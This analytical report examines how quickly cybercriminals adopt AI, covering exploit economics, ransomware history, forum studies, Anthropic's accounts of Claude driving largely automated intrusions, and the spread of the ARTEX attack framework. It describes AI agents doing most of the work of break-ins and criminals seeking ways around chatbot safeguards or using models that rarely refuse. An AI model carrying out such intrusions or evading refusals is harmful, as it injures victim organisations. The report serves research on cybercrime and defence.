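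Criminals have to turn access into money, and Herley thinks outsiders underestimate how hard this is. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", often people who don't realise what they are doing, to receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. A mule can be used for only one or two transfers. The supply of mules limits this kind of theft far more than the supply of passwords does, which would explain why stolen bank details sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. Using AI to steal ten times as many passwords would therefore add little to thieves' income, but using it to recruit mules might add a lot.

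Other ways of making money looked no better. Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million. His figures date from 2012 and earlier, and he mentions ransomware only briefly, as a strategy that works best on people without good backups. Ransomware soon became one of the most profitable crimes on the internet. His condition for profit still held, but a forecast of criminals' income based on his figures would have been badly wrong.

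### Why an old exploit stays in use

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) explains when criminals replace an exploit. Building a new one takes skilled work, while keeping an old one going costs very little, so "work-averse" attackers stay with what they have until it stops earning enough. The model covers mass attackers, who want many victims of any sort, but not specialised groups that pursue a few valuable targets.

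An old exploit loses value as computer owners install *patches*, the updates that repair flaws. If *N* is the number of computers, *θ* the share with the flaw and *λ* the rate of patching, then *Nθe*^(−*λt*) computers are still open to attack after time *t*. A new exploit that costs *C* is not yet worth building while

*C*/(*rN*) > [*δ*/(*λ* + *δ*)] × (*θ*′ − *θ*).

Here *r* is the revenue per computer, *δ* measures how much the attacker prefers money now to money later, and *θ*′ is the share of computers that the old and new exploits reach between them. The new exploit's value to the attacker depends on how many computers it reaches that the old one doesn't.

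A simplified example shows why attackers wait. Suppose a new exploit costs $30,000 and works on 500,000 computers, each worth 10 cents to an attacker. The old exploit still works on 400,000 of them, so the new one would add only $10,000 in revenue and lose money. If owners patch the old flaw on half of those 400,000 computers within a year, the new exploit would then add 300,000 computers and break even.

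The model predicts that mass attackers will use only one exploit for each version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to move on to new ones. Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on records from more than a million computers running Symantec security software. The records, collected in July 2013, cover up to three years of attacks on each computer. They matched each attack to the flaw it targeted and looked at pairs of successive attacks on similar computers. When the two attacks were less than about 800 days apart, the second was more likely to target the same flaw than a new one.

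Some of this repetition may not come from attackers' choices. A worm, which is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, can keep attacking for years after its author has lost interest. The sample of data that Allodi and colleagues print includes a flaw that the Conficker worm had used since 2008. Security software also recognises known attacks more easily than new ones, so the records probably miss some new exploits.

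*Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reports that attackers reuse the same exploits for about 600 days before replacing them on a large scale. It also reports that exploit kits, criminal packages that try several exploits on each victim, had in recent years contained only three or four exploits each. In the criminal market that *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) examined, exploits cost between $150 and $8,000, and a new one for a given company's software typically appeared about every six months.

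Criminals therefore leave most known flaws alone. Allodi and colleagues cite earlier findings that web attackers used about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases, or 0.2 percent. The share is somewhat higher now. At the end of 2025, the US government's catalogue of known exploited flaws had just under 1,500 entries, about 0.5 percent of the more than 300,000 flaws published. The catalogue includes only flaws with solid evidence of exploitation, and counts that include any detected attempt come to several percent. The share is a poor measure of the number of attacks, since criminals can use one flaw millions of times. It could fall while attacks increase, if AI finds new flaws faster than criminals can use them.

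Criminals can also break in without an exploit. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon, which found that attackers exploited a flaw in 20 percent of data breaches, abused login details in 22 percent and used deceptive messages in 16 percent. The security firm Mandiant, whose clients are a different set of victims, found that attackers exploited a flaw in 33 percent of the cases where it could identify how they got in. Google counted 90 flaws in 2025 that attackers exploited before the software's maker had a fix. Much of the other exploitation involved flaws with an available patch that the owner had not installed. An attacker who can buy a working password or use a two-year-old exploit has little reason to pay for a new exploit.

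All this depends on new exploits being expensive. Allodi and colleagues point out that as their cost approaches zero, the work-averse attacker becomes the all-powerful attacker of traditional security theory, who may use any flaw at any time. If AI writes reliable exploits cheaply, forecasters should not expect the 800-day delay to continue. The data behind that figure long predate the rise in AI-driven hacking in autumn 2026, which may reflect such a fall in cost.

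### Six stages, and what held ransomware back

Cost also explains why some criminal inventions never spread. The six-stage curve that Hughes and colleagues take from *Silicon den* (2021), by Ross Anderson and colleagues, covers other obstacles too. Ransomware is a good test of the curve because it has a long history and criminals took unusually long to adopt it.

| Stage | What it means | In the case of ransomware |
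|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What has to exist before anyone can start | Strong encryption, and computers full of files that people need |
| Barriers to entry | What a pioneer must have | The skill to write malicious software whose encryption victims cannot undo |
| Pathways to scale | Ways to grow beyond the first trials | Spam, and networks of computers that other criminals had already hijacked |
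| Bottlenecks | What still holds back growth | Collecting the ransom without being caught |
| Defenders | Whether anyone effective stands in the way | Backups, patches and police action |
| Saturation | What finally ends growth | Competition for victims who are able and willing to pay |

In 1989, somebody mailed out the first known ransomware on thousands of floppy disks that supposedly contained information about AIDS. The program on them scrambled the names of the victim's files and displayed a demand for $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. Experts could reverse the damage because the program contained everything needed to undo it.

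In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described how to fix that weakness. In their version, the program carried a public key that could only lock files, and the attacker kept the private key that unlocked them, so studying the program would no longer help the victim. They also suggested that an attacker could demand electronic money.

For the next 17 years, few criminals made much money from the idea, although some had the skill to use it. A program called Gpcode used this kind of encryption in the mid-2000s, and by 2008 its key was too long for researchers to break. CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013 and soon had imitators, typically demanded about $300. The US Justice Department reported that CryptoLocker had attacked more than 234,000 computers by April 2014, and cited one estimate that victims paid $27 million in its first two months.

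A common explanation is that ransomware needed Bitcoin, the digital currency that started in 2009, to become widespread. The mechanism is convincing because victims make the irreversible Bitcoin payment themselves, so the criminals need no money mules.

Bitcoin's invention doesn't fully explain CryptoLocker's timing, because Bitcoin had existed for more than four years by then. CryptoLocker also accepted prepaid vouchers. In 2011 and 2012, other criminals had used such vouchers to collect "fines" from people whose screens they had locked with fake police notices. Symantec estimated the proceeds at more than $5 million a year, so criminals could collect small ransoms from many people without Bitcoin. CryptoLocker also had a better way to spread, through a large network of hijacked computers that its operators had built to steal from bank accounts.

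Even with Bitcoin, collecting ransoms depended on victims' trust and some customer service. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days, but by August it had brought in only about $140,000. It directed victims to three Bitcoin addresses, so the attackers could not easily tell who had paid, and word spread that paying did not bring files back. The United States blamed North Korea, which may have had aims other than money.

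The argument that Bitcoin enabled ransomware is much stronger for large ransoms. In 2021 the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin, which was too much to send in prepaid vouchers. The difficulty of collecting payment did hold ransomware back, but Bitcoin explains the later growth of ransomware better than it explains why the boom began in 2013. If the capability includes a safe way to collect the money, the adoption lag was closer to four years than to 17.

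Defenders and saturation have limited ransomware since then but have not ended it. In mid-2014 an international police operation took over the network that had spread CryptoLocker, but other groups took its place. CyberDefenders' *Cyberattack* cites Verizon's 2026 report, in which ransomware appeared in 48 percent of breaches, up from 44 percent a year earlier, and 69 percent of victims refused to pay. AI that let gangs break into twice as many companies would double their income only if the additional victims were as willing to pay as the earlier ones.

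The scheme suggests that the effect of a new AI tool depends on which stage it helps with. Coding help makes it easier to start a criminal business, but it will do little for one that already has enough code and lacks customers, money mules or victims who pay.

### What criminals on forums did with AI

Hughes and colleagues tested whether AI was making the stages that mattered easier. They took every discussion thread in CrimeBB, their collection of posts on cybercrime forums, that contained words such as "GPT", "Claude" or "vibe coding" (getting an AI system to write code from plain-language requests). They kept the threads that started after 1 November 2022, the start of the month in which ChatGPT was released, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

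That figure includes threads that aren't about AI-assisted crime, because the search also picked up ordinary uses of words like "model" and "prompt". When the researchers had an AI model sort the threads, it classified 97.3 percent as not about AI-assisted coding or hacking.

The researchers then closely read 300 random threads, another 300 spread across the topics that a statistical program had found, and the 2,603 that the AI model had flagged. About 80 percent of the flagged threads were relevant, but the model nearly always got the finer categories wrong, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome an obstacle. The flagged threads were also misleading because they were mostly about coding, while other uses were far more common in the random samples. One researcher went on to read more than 20,000 further discussions.

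Criminals used AI most successfully in schemes that already relied on automation and earned little per unit. People filled websites with AI-written text to attract visitors and advertising money, ran fake social media accounts, or sold AI-written e-books, often earning a few hundred dollars a week. Romance scammers used AI to talk to more victims at once or to clone a voice. As early as 2023, one group was selling AI-made nude images of real women for a dollar each. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of AI agents running the everyday business of ransomware or hijacked computers.

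More output did not always mean more profit. Website owners complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and they produced even more pages to make up for earning less from each one. Some romance scammers thought they were losing victims to chatbots, which offered cheaper companionship. Both are examples of saturation, the last of Anderson's stages.

AI coding tools mainly helped people who could already code. They used the tools for general tasks, often in their legitimate jobs, where they would once have searched online for an answer. Beginners found that they had to know what to ask for and how to spot mistakes. One forum user warned that people without a basic grasp of code would not know which part had broken or how to ask a chatbot to fix it.

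Beginners also had an easier option in the ready-made scripts that filled the forums. Some were for sale, and others were free because they no longer worked as well. Using a script that somebody else has tested requires no understanding and little money. In the work-averse model, AI-written code was the new exploit that takes a lot of work up front, and the old scripts still earned enough.

Safeguards on commercial chatbots also made AI harder for criminals to adopt. After late 2024, users complained that ways around the safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. For a time, sellers advertised "dark" AI models for crime, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these helped beginners. The apparent developers of one well-known product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

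There was also a social reason why chatbots did not replace other teachers. Many newcomers join a hacking forum for company, status and belonging as well as knowledge. They learn by watching and asking experienced members, who mock those who take shortcuts. One user objected to AI-written posts, saying that people came to the forum for human contact. This culture probably slows adoption most among hackers who take pride in their skill. In the forums devoted to fraud, members talked more like small-time marketers, and few of them would reject a profitable tool because it was a shortcut.

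Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had brought large gains, someone on the forums would have sold the tools or taught the method. This argument works well for low-level criminals, who sell one another almost everything, but it is weaker for the closed groups that CrimeBB largely misses. A fall in discussion can also mean either that a method worked or that it failed. Posts about AI-written articles declined after an early peak, and the researchers think this was because the method worked and became routine. Posts about "dark" AI models also declined, apparently because the models disappointed people.

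Hughes and colleagues' findings changed within months. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, they wrote that criminals were not widely using AI as a skill multiplier for coding specific to cybercrime. *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the University of Edinburgh's public summary of the findings, quoted the researchers' message to industry, "don't panic yet". The researchers then added threads up to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290. They saw forum members take up Claude for coding on a large scale from January 2026, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry did.

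Even then, most of this was general programming for illegal businesses, and beginners still struggled. Many people announced that they had finished a project with AI and then complained that they could not make money from it. But where a tool was cheap, already on sale and useful for ordinary work, criminals adopted it almost as quickly as legal firms did. The economics of attack therefore supports forecasting a long lag for new kinds of attack that need costly development, and a short one for AI that does a criminal's routine work.

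### Mentions of AI on the Dread forum

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, November 2026) tracks how talk of AI spread through different parts of the fraud business. It draws on 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a large dark web discussion forum, from February 2018 to January 2026. The study arranges the communities in the order of a typical fraud: acquiring technical tools, obtaining stolen data, learning techniques, forging identities, carrying out the fraud and cashing out.

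Only 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30 percent, mentioned AI. One hacking community accounted for 62 percent of them. AI had become an ordinary subject there, since posts about it drew no more replies than other posts. In the communities that dealt in stolen card data, where AI came up less often, posts about it typically drew eight comments, compared with four for other posts.

Sundriyal and colleagues report that mentions of AI rose about 20-fold after ChatGPT's release, from 1.4 a month to 29.1. They averaged the later mentions over 35 months, but December 2022 to January 2026 is 38 months. Dividing by 38 gives 26.8 a month, a rise of nearly 19-fold. Both increases are large, but they are hard to interpret because almost everyone talked more about AI in those years.

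AI came up late in the communities closest to the money. It was first mentioned in the execution community in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in the cash-out community in February 2025, after 27 months. But there were only three mentions in total in the execution community and five in the cash-out community. If three mentions fell at random over the 38 months, there would be about a 15 percent chance that none came in the first 18, so the delay in the execution community could easily be luck. The chance that none of five random mentions came in the first 27 months is only about 0.2 percent, which is better evidence of a delay in the cash-out community. Still, several of those five could come from one conversation, and AI was a more common topic everywhere by 2025.

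Criminals might be slow to adopt AI if it did little to help them cash out. A delay could also come from how information spreads on the forum. About 72 percent of the users posted in only one of the nine communities, while the 9 percent who were active at three or more steps of the fraud wrote almost half of all the content. The people who handle the money may learn of a new method only when one of these few well-connected users tells them about it.

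But criminals may have used AI before they mentioned it on the forum. Sundriyal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether AI was of little use at these steps, had yet to arrive, or went undiscussed in a semi-public forum. Some fraudsters were clearly using it, since Americans reported losing more than $893 million to AI-enabled fraud in 2025. The 18 and 27 months are therefore poor estimates of the adoption lag. The CrimeBB and Dread data also both end before autumn 2026, so they cannot show whether forum criminals took part in that season's rise in AI-driven hacking.

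## How ready-made tools end the delay

Beginners on hacking forums prefer ready-made scripts. These are an example of *packaging*, in which an expert turns a capability that needs expertise into a tool or service that other people can run. Packaging can end an adoption lag quickly, because people who couldn't build the tool now need only a copy of it.

Suppose it takes $60,000 of expert work to build a system that would earn a gang an extra $12,000 a year after running costs. A gang that built its own would need five years to recover the money, and few gangs can count on lasting that long. But if one developer built the system and sold it to 100 gangs for $2,000 each, the developer would make a $140,000 profit and each gang would be $10,000 better off after a year. The number of users could go from zero to 100 without any improvement in the underlying technology.

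Ready-made attack tools can also come from legitimate developers. Companies hire hackers to attack their systems and find weaknesses, a practice called *penetration testing*, and the tools for this work also suit criminals. The criminal underground has no outside investors, as Hughes and colleagues pointed out, but it can copy tools that the legitimate security industry has already paid for.

### Exploit kits and rented attacks

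Blackhole, an exploit kit that appeared in 2010, cost about $500 a month to rent. Its author chose the exploits and kept them working, so customers only had to steer victims to it. The security firm Sophos found that nearly 30 percent of the threats it detected between October 2011 and March 2012 came from Blackhole or led to it. Russian police arrested the author in October 2013, when he reportedly had more than 1,000 customers. The kit soon fell out of use because nobody updated it, and criminals moved to its rivals.

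Other services rented out attacks that flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Webstresser charged as little as €15 a month. When police closed it in April 2018, it had more than 136,000 registered users, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, held it responsible for four million attacks. That December the FBI acted against 15 similar services. Ben Collier and colleagues found that such attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks afterward.

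The fall in attacks after the rented services closed is better evidence for the effect of packaging than Blackhole's popularity is. If Blackhole had never existed, its customers might have used another kit. But when the rented services closed, many of their customers evidently could not carry out the attacks themselves, or did not think it worth the trouble.

Both kinds of service depended on a few people who ran or updated them, so police could interrupt the attacks by arresting those people or seizing their servers. Police can't interrupt attacks this way when anyone can download and keep the tool.

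### From one espionage campaign to many kinds of attacker

The first well-documented case of largely automated AI hacking involved attackers who could build their own system. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The AI made mistakes, such as reporting login details that didn't work, so somebody had to check its results.

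*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) attributes the campaign's danger to the software the group had built around Claude, which let the model carry out successive stages of an attack and decide what to do next. The group used 30 hacking techniques, but dozens of less dangerous Claude users had tried about as many. The surrounding software was scarcer than the techniques, but software is easy to copy.

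Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts: how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the user did or could have done. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second.

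Users also began to ask less often for help with building tools and more often for help inside networks they had already entered. Still, over the whole year, 69 percent of the accounts sought help with building tools, and only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) used the model for *lateral movement*, which means getting from one computer in a network to others. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for all accounts, partly because the scoring gives such techniques extra weight.

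The rise from 33 to 56 percent doesn't mean successful attacks rose as much. Because the score is a sum, someone who wrote malicious software and never used it can still score highly, and Guru and colleagues stress that the scores don't predict success. They chose accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail, and they accept that better detection may explain some of the increase. The share can also rise without the number of higher-risk accounts growing much. If 500 of the accounts belonged to the first six months and 332 to the second, the group at medium risk or higher would have grown only from about 168 to 186.

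The users' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their risk score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). If skill were still the main obstacle to attacking, the most skilled users should have stood out more. However, Anthropic's analysts may find it hard to judge people's skill from their requests to a chatbot.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the state-linked group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company's investigators looked at. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A suspected Russian spy used AI to run most stages of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters copied login tokens from more than 40 companies' cloud accounts in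 about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

Two undergraduates in China provide the clearest sign that attackers no longer needed a state's resources. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) reports that their automated system searched for unknown software flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. The students also directed groups of AI agents against roughly fifty organisations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

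These hackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were on general sale, rather than Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic adds that free frameworks such as PentAGI reproduce much of the software that the state-linked group had to build, so later attackers could start by downloading one. But it also says that it picked the most notable and novel cases, which are not typical of misuse. The cases therefore show that criminals and lone hackers had adopted the method, but not how many had done so.

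### ARTEX

Researchers have been able to count copies of one framework, ARTEX, a penetration-testing program that works with almost any language model. The user states an objective in ordinary words, and AI agents work towards it with little supervision. Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, published it for free on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in July or August 2026 (accounts differ). Attackers were using it by August. Li withdrew the code on 8 October, objecting that others had abused it and denying responsibility for their crimes.

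People control ARTEX through a web page called a console, and many leave theirs visible to the whole internet. The security firm Intezer counted these consoles in records of internet scans from 1 June to 24 November. *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that fewer than 10 new consoles appeared each week in August, and between 900 and 1,300 each week after Li withdrew the code. The total reached 8,427, of which 7,596 appeared after the withdrawal.

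ARTEX was already spreading quickly before its original code was withdrawn, so the withdrawal should not be treated as the cause. Of the 831 consoles that had appeared by 8 October, only about 45 can date from August. Nearly 800 must therefore have appeared from the start of September, or about 140 a week. The weekly number had grown more than tenfold while the original code was still online. The withdrawal clearly failed to stop ARTEX, and the attention it drew may have helped it spread.

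Someone published an English translation on the day of the withdrawal, but the translation was not the main reason for the later growth either. Of the consoles whose language Intezer could identify, 80 percent were in Chinese and 19 percent in English. Even if all the English-language consoles appeared after 8 October, they would make up only about a fifth of the later total.

Intezer's total of 8,427 is a count of internet addresses, not of attackers who have adopted ARTEX. A console that moves to another server is counted twice, one attacker can run several consoles, and many belong to security researchers or to companies testing their own defences. The count also misses consoles that their users have hidden. Half of the consoles were visible for eight days or less, and about one in six (1,458) for 30 days or more. Some users may have tried ARTEX and lost interest, while others may have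 moved or hidden their consoles.

Other firms reported lower numbers. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counts 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX by early November, 1,608 of them still live. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, gives 1,465 for the same week, based on scans by the security firm Censys. Intezer's weekly figures imply a running total of at least 4,400 by then, so the totals depend heavily on the method. The growth is harder to dismiss, because Intezer used one method throughout and its weekly number rose about a hundredfold. Even if nine in ten consoles belonged to researchers, more than 800 would belong to other people.

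Free availability alone did not produce this growth. PentAGI and another framework, Cairn, were online before June 2026, yet ARTEX overtook them by a wide margin. ARTEX may have been easier to use, or the language models that drive such frameworks may have become good and cheap enough only around that time. Early successes may also have drawn imitators, as they did with hijacking. We can't tell from the counts which of these explanations are right.

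Publicity helped ARTEX spread further in November. The FBI issued a warning about it on the 13th, and the European Commission confirmed on the 19th that it had been attacked by hackers using an AI tool. On the 20th, GitHub users were copying the English version of ARTEX about once every two minutes. Many of them were probably defenders who wanted to study it, but would-be attackers can also learn what to look for from a warning that names a tool.

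ARTEX also changed as it spread. The security firm ReversingLabs examined 184 copies that users had set up and found 11 offshoots. These variations make it hard for defenders to block the tool by its known traces, a method that works better when every customer rents the same product from one supplier.

### What governments reported

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) discussed the autumn's attacks in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, the month ARTEX consoles began to multiply.

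The NCSC attributed the rise to free hacking frameworks combined with cheap, capable open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers need both a framework and a model to drive it. Commercial providers can ban an attacker at any time, but open-weight models avoid that risk, and a reseller can supply a new account when a provider closes the old one.

The NCSC added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that the AI agents rely on tools that ordinary attackers already had. But it concluded that the frameworks make attackers more capable, because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. Packaging would be expected to have this effect, since it puts existing parts together so that more people can use them. Because the weaknesses and tools are not new, established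 defences still work. The agency thought that good basic security could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

The reported "marked rise" comes without a figure, and it may be exaggerated because these attacks are easy to spot. The frameworks make so many attempts that they set off alarms, as the agency noted, so victims probably notice them more often than they notice a patient human intruder. Some of the increase could also come from attackers who used to break in by other means.

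The FBI warned on 13 November that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once, according to Greig (2026), *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. However, the best-known cases don't prove that beginners can carry out such attacks. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for one of the largest, an attack through the software company ConnectWise. Experts may have been the first to use a tool that beginners could also run.

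The alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), reports that attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. After the attack on ConnectWise's backup service, the hackers tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers' organisations. The alert describes these only as attempts, so the number of organisations harmed may be much smaller.

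The FBI found that users mostly ran ARTEX with Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's low-cost Flash models, which rarely refused requests that users presented as penetration testing. Amazon's investigators, whom Greig also cites, described groups that avoided even that small expense by using ARTEX to steal login keys for AI services, then using those keys to pay for further theft.

By Herley's reasoning, costs this low should make many more targets worth attacking. The FBI described ARTEX as good at finding neglected systems, such as old services and websites for suppliers, which fits this prediction. The NCSC similarly warned that within minutes AI can find a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

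On 22 October, the European Commission detected a cyberattack on its systems. A spokesperson confirmed it four weeks later, after press reports, and called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not name the tool. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) says the news site POLITICO reported that the EU's own cybersecurity team had identified the tool as ARTEX. The incident reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days. The Commission itself had taken several services offline as a precaution. It found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes the attack as the first the EU had reported that used an AI tool.

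Indian authorities reported attacks that ended in theft. Criminals have long found it harder to get money out than to break in, but these attackers altered business records and approvals so that the victims' own payment systems sent the money. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that in one campaign against Indian companies, AI agents cut the time between entry and final damage from days to a few hours. The national cybersecurity agency did not publish the amount stolen, so it is unclear how much easier AI made it to get the money out.

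By December, American officials saw ARTEX as one example of a wider shift towards largely automated attacks, according to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The NCSC had named five other frameworks and observed that such tools come and go. If that is right, a fall in the number of ARTEX consoles would not mean that attackers had given up on AI.

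In the days around the FBI's November warning, Microsoft's email service failed, American air traffic stopped for hours and several large banks had problems. In *What is ARTEX?*, Stanton (2026) found no evidence linking those outages to ARTEX. An estimate of the attack rate based on that week's headlines would have been too high.

### What "AI-linked" can mean

The figure in the CBS News headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) depends on what the people behind it counted as a link, so it doesn't by itself show that AI has almost taken over ransomware. A gang might use a chatbot to translate its ransom note, to write part of its software, or to run the entire break-in. If 84 gangs in 100 did the first and three did the last, 84 percent and 3 percent would both be correct answers to how much ransomware involves AI.

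Readers also need to know which attacks the figure covers and how anyone determined that AI was involved. One security company's customers are not a random sample of victims, and investigators can rarely see how a gang wrote its software. An earlier working paper with a similar claim, released in 2025 by MIT's business school and the company Safe Security, attributed about 80 percent of some 2,800 ransomware attacks to groups that used AI. Security researchers objected that it treated well-known gangs as AI users without evidence, and MIT took the paper down that November.

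Even if the 84 percent figure were sound, it would measure only how many gangs use AI, not whether ransomware attacks had increased or whether AI had made them more successful.

### Why the forums looked so quiet

The forum research found that AI had changed little for most cybercriminals. The events of autumn 2026 do not necessarily contradict this, because the studies covered different people at different times and counted different things.

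| Evidence | Period | Whose activity it covers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to July 2026 | Members of cybercrime forums | Discussion threads |
| Guru and colleagues | March 2025 to March 2026 | Claude users whom Anthropic caught | Banned accounts, by risk |
| Intezer's count of ARTEX | June to November 2026 | Anyone with a visible console | Internet addresses |
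| NCSC | From September 2026 | Attackers who target organisations | Reported incidents, with no total |

The forum research missed ARTEX because its data ended too early. The latest threads in the data date from 10 July 2026, before or within weeks of ARTEX's release and about two months before the rise that the NCSC observed.

Timing cannot explain the contrast with Anthropic's banned accounts, because those data overlap with the forum study by a full year. The difference here is in whom the researchers studied. Anthropic studied people it had already caught misusing Claude, and it knew their activity in detail. Hughes and colleagues searched the forum posts of a large population, most of whom were doing something else, and left out state hackers and organised crime groups. Both findings could easily be true, with a few hundred AI users becoming more dangerous while a much larger number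 of forum members gained little.

The two studies agree in places. Both found that people mainly wanted help writing code. The forum members began moving to Claude for coding in large numbers in January 2026, during the six months when Anthropic's risk scores were higher.

Hughes and colleagues had also argued that if AI brought large gains, somebody would package them in a ready-made tool. Somebody did so with ARTEX and gave it away. Later events therefore support the researchers' explanation of the delay, although their advice not to panic yet was out of date within months.

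It is still unclear whether the same forum members now use ARTEX. Four in five of its readable consoles were in Chinese, while the forum study drew heavily on English-language sites, so its users and the forum members may barely overlap. State-backed hackers and experienced gangs may have carried out most of the serious attacks so far. If so, the delay has ended for them, while low-skilled criminals may still be at an earlier stage. Forum threads from after September 2026 would be the best place to check, since beginners who fail with a new tool tend to complain there.

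## Which attackers took up AI quickly and which slowly

Low-skilled hackers got an easy AI tool only in 2026, but many other attackers have had easy tools for years. Some adopted AI within months, while others have hardly started. Comparing them lets us test explanations for the adoption lag. If lack of skill were the whole explanation, for instance, everyone with an easy tool should have adopted AI at about the same speed.

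### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery

People who make sexual images of others without consent adopted AI almost at once. In late 2017 a Reddit user posted pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of celebrities. The word "deepfake" comes from that user's name.

The best counts of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such imagery online and gets it removed. Good image-generating models that anyone could download appeared in August 2022. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that its analysts first saw AI-made abuse images in spring 2023, about eight months later. Offenders had probably started earlier, since analysts could find images only after someone had made and shared them.

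In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. AI-generated material is still a small share of the abuse imagery the charity deals with.

The growth is less steady than the video figures suggest. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the 2025 total only 14 percent above the previous year's. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images, so the number of still images must have fallen by roughly a third in 2025. It rose again in 2026, and in October the IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the numbers as 6,310 for the half-year and 4,512 for 2025.

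Some offenders may have moved from images to video in 2025. But the counts also depend on where analysts look, and one large collection can change a year's total. The counts are good evidence that offenders use AI regularly, but weaker evidence of how quickly that use is growing.

Reports from victims are closer to a measure of harm. The IWF and Childline, a British counselling service, run a helpline for children whose sexual images are online or might end up there. Since 2025 children have been able to say whether they think an image is fake. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 397 reports of images that children thought were fake in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026. Analysts judged the imagery illegal in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports. The figures include fakes made with ordinary editing software,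 and some of the increase may come from more children knowing about the helpline.

Lack of technical skill was the main obstacle to making child sexual abuse images with AI, and that obstacle has largely gone. According to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), offenders once needed several separate tools, but single applications now do everything and require no technical expertise. Few other obstacles remain, because making the image is itself a crime and does harm, so an offender needs no weapon, accomplice or way to move money.

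### Fraud

Fraudsters used AI before chatbots were popular, but only occasionally. In 2019 a British energy company sent €220,000 to criminals after a phone caller used what the company's insurer believed was an AI copy of a senior executive's voice. ChatGPT and cheap voice cloning became available to almost anyone in late 2022 and early 2023. By March 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission was warning families about calls from scammers who had cloned a relative's voice.

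The best figures on scale come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025, 22,364 complaints contained AI-related information, about 2 percent of all complaints. The people who filed them reported losing $893 million, about 4 percent of all losses. According to the trade site PPC Land, this was the first IC3 annual report to count AI separately, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.

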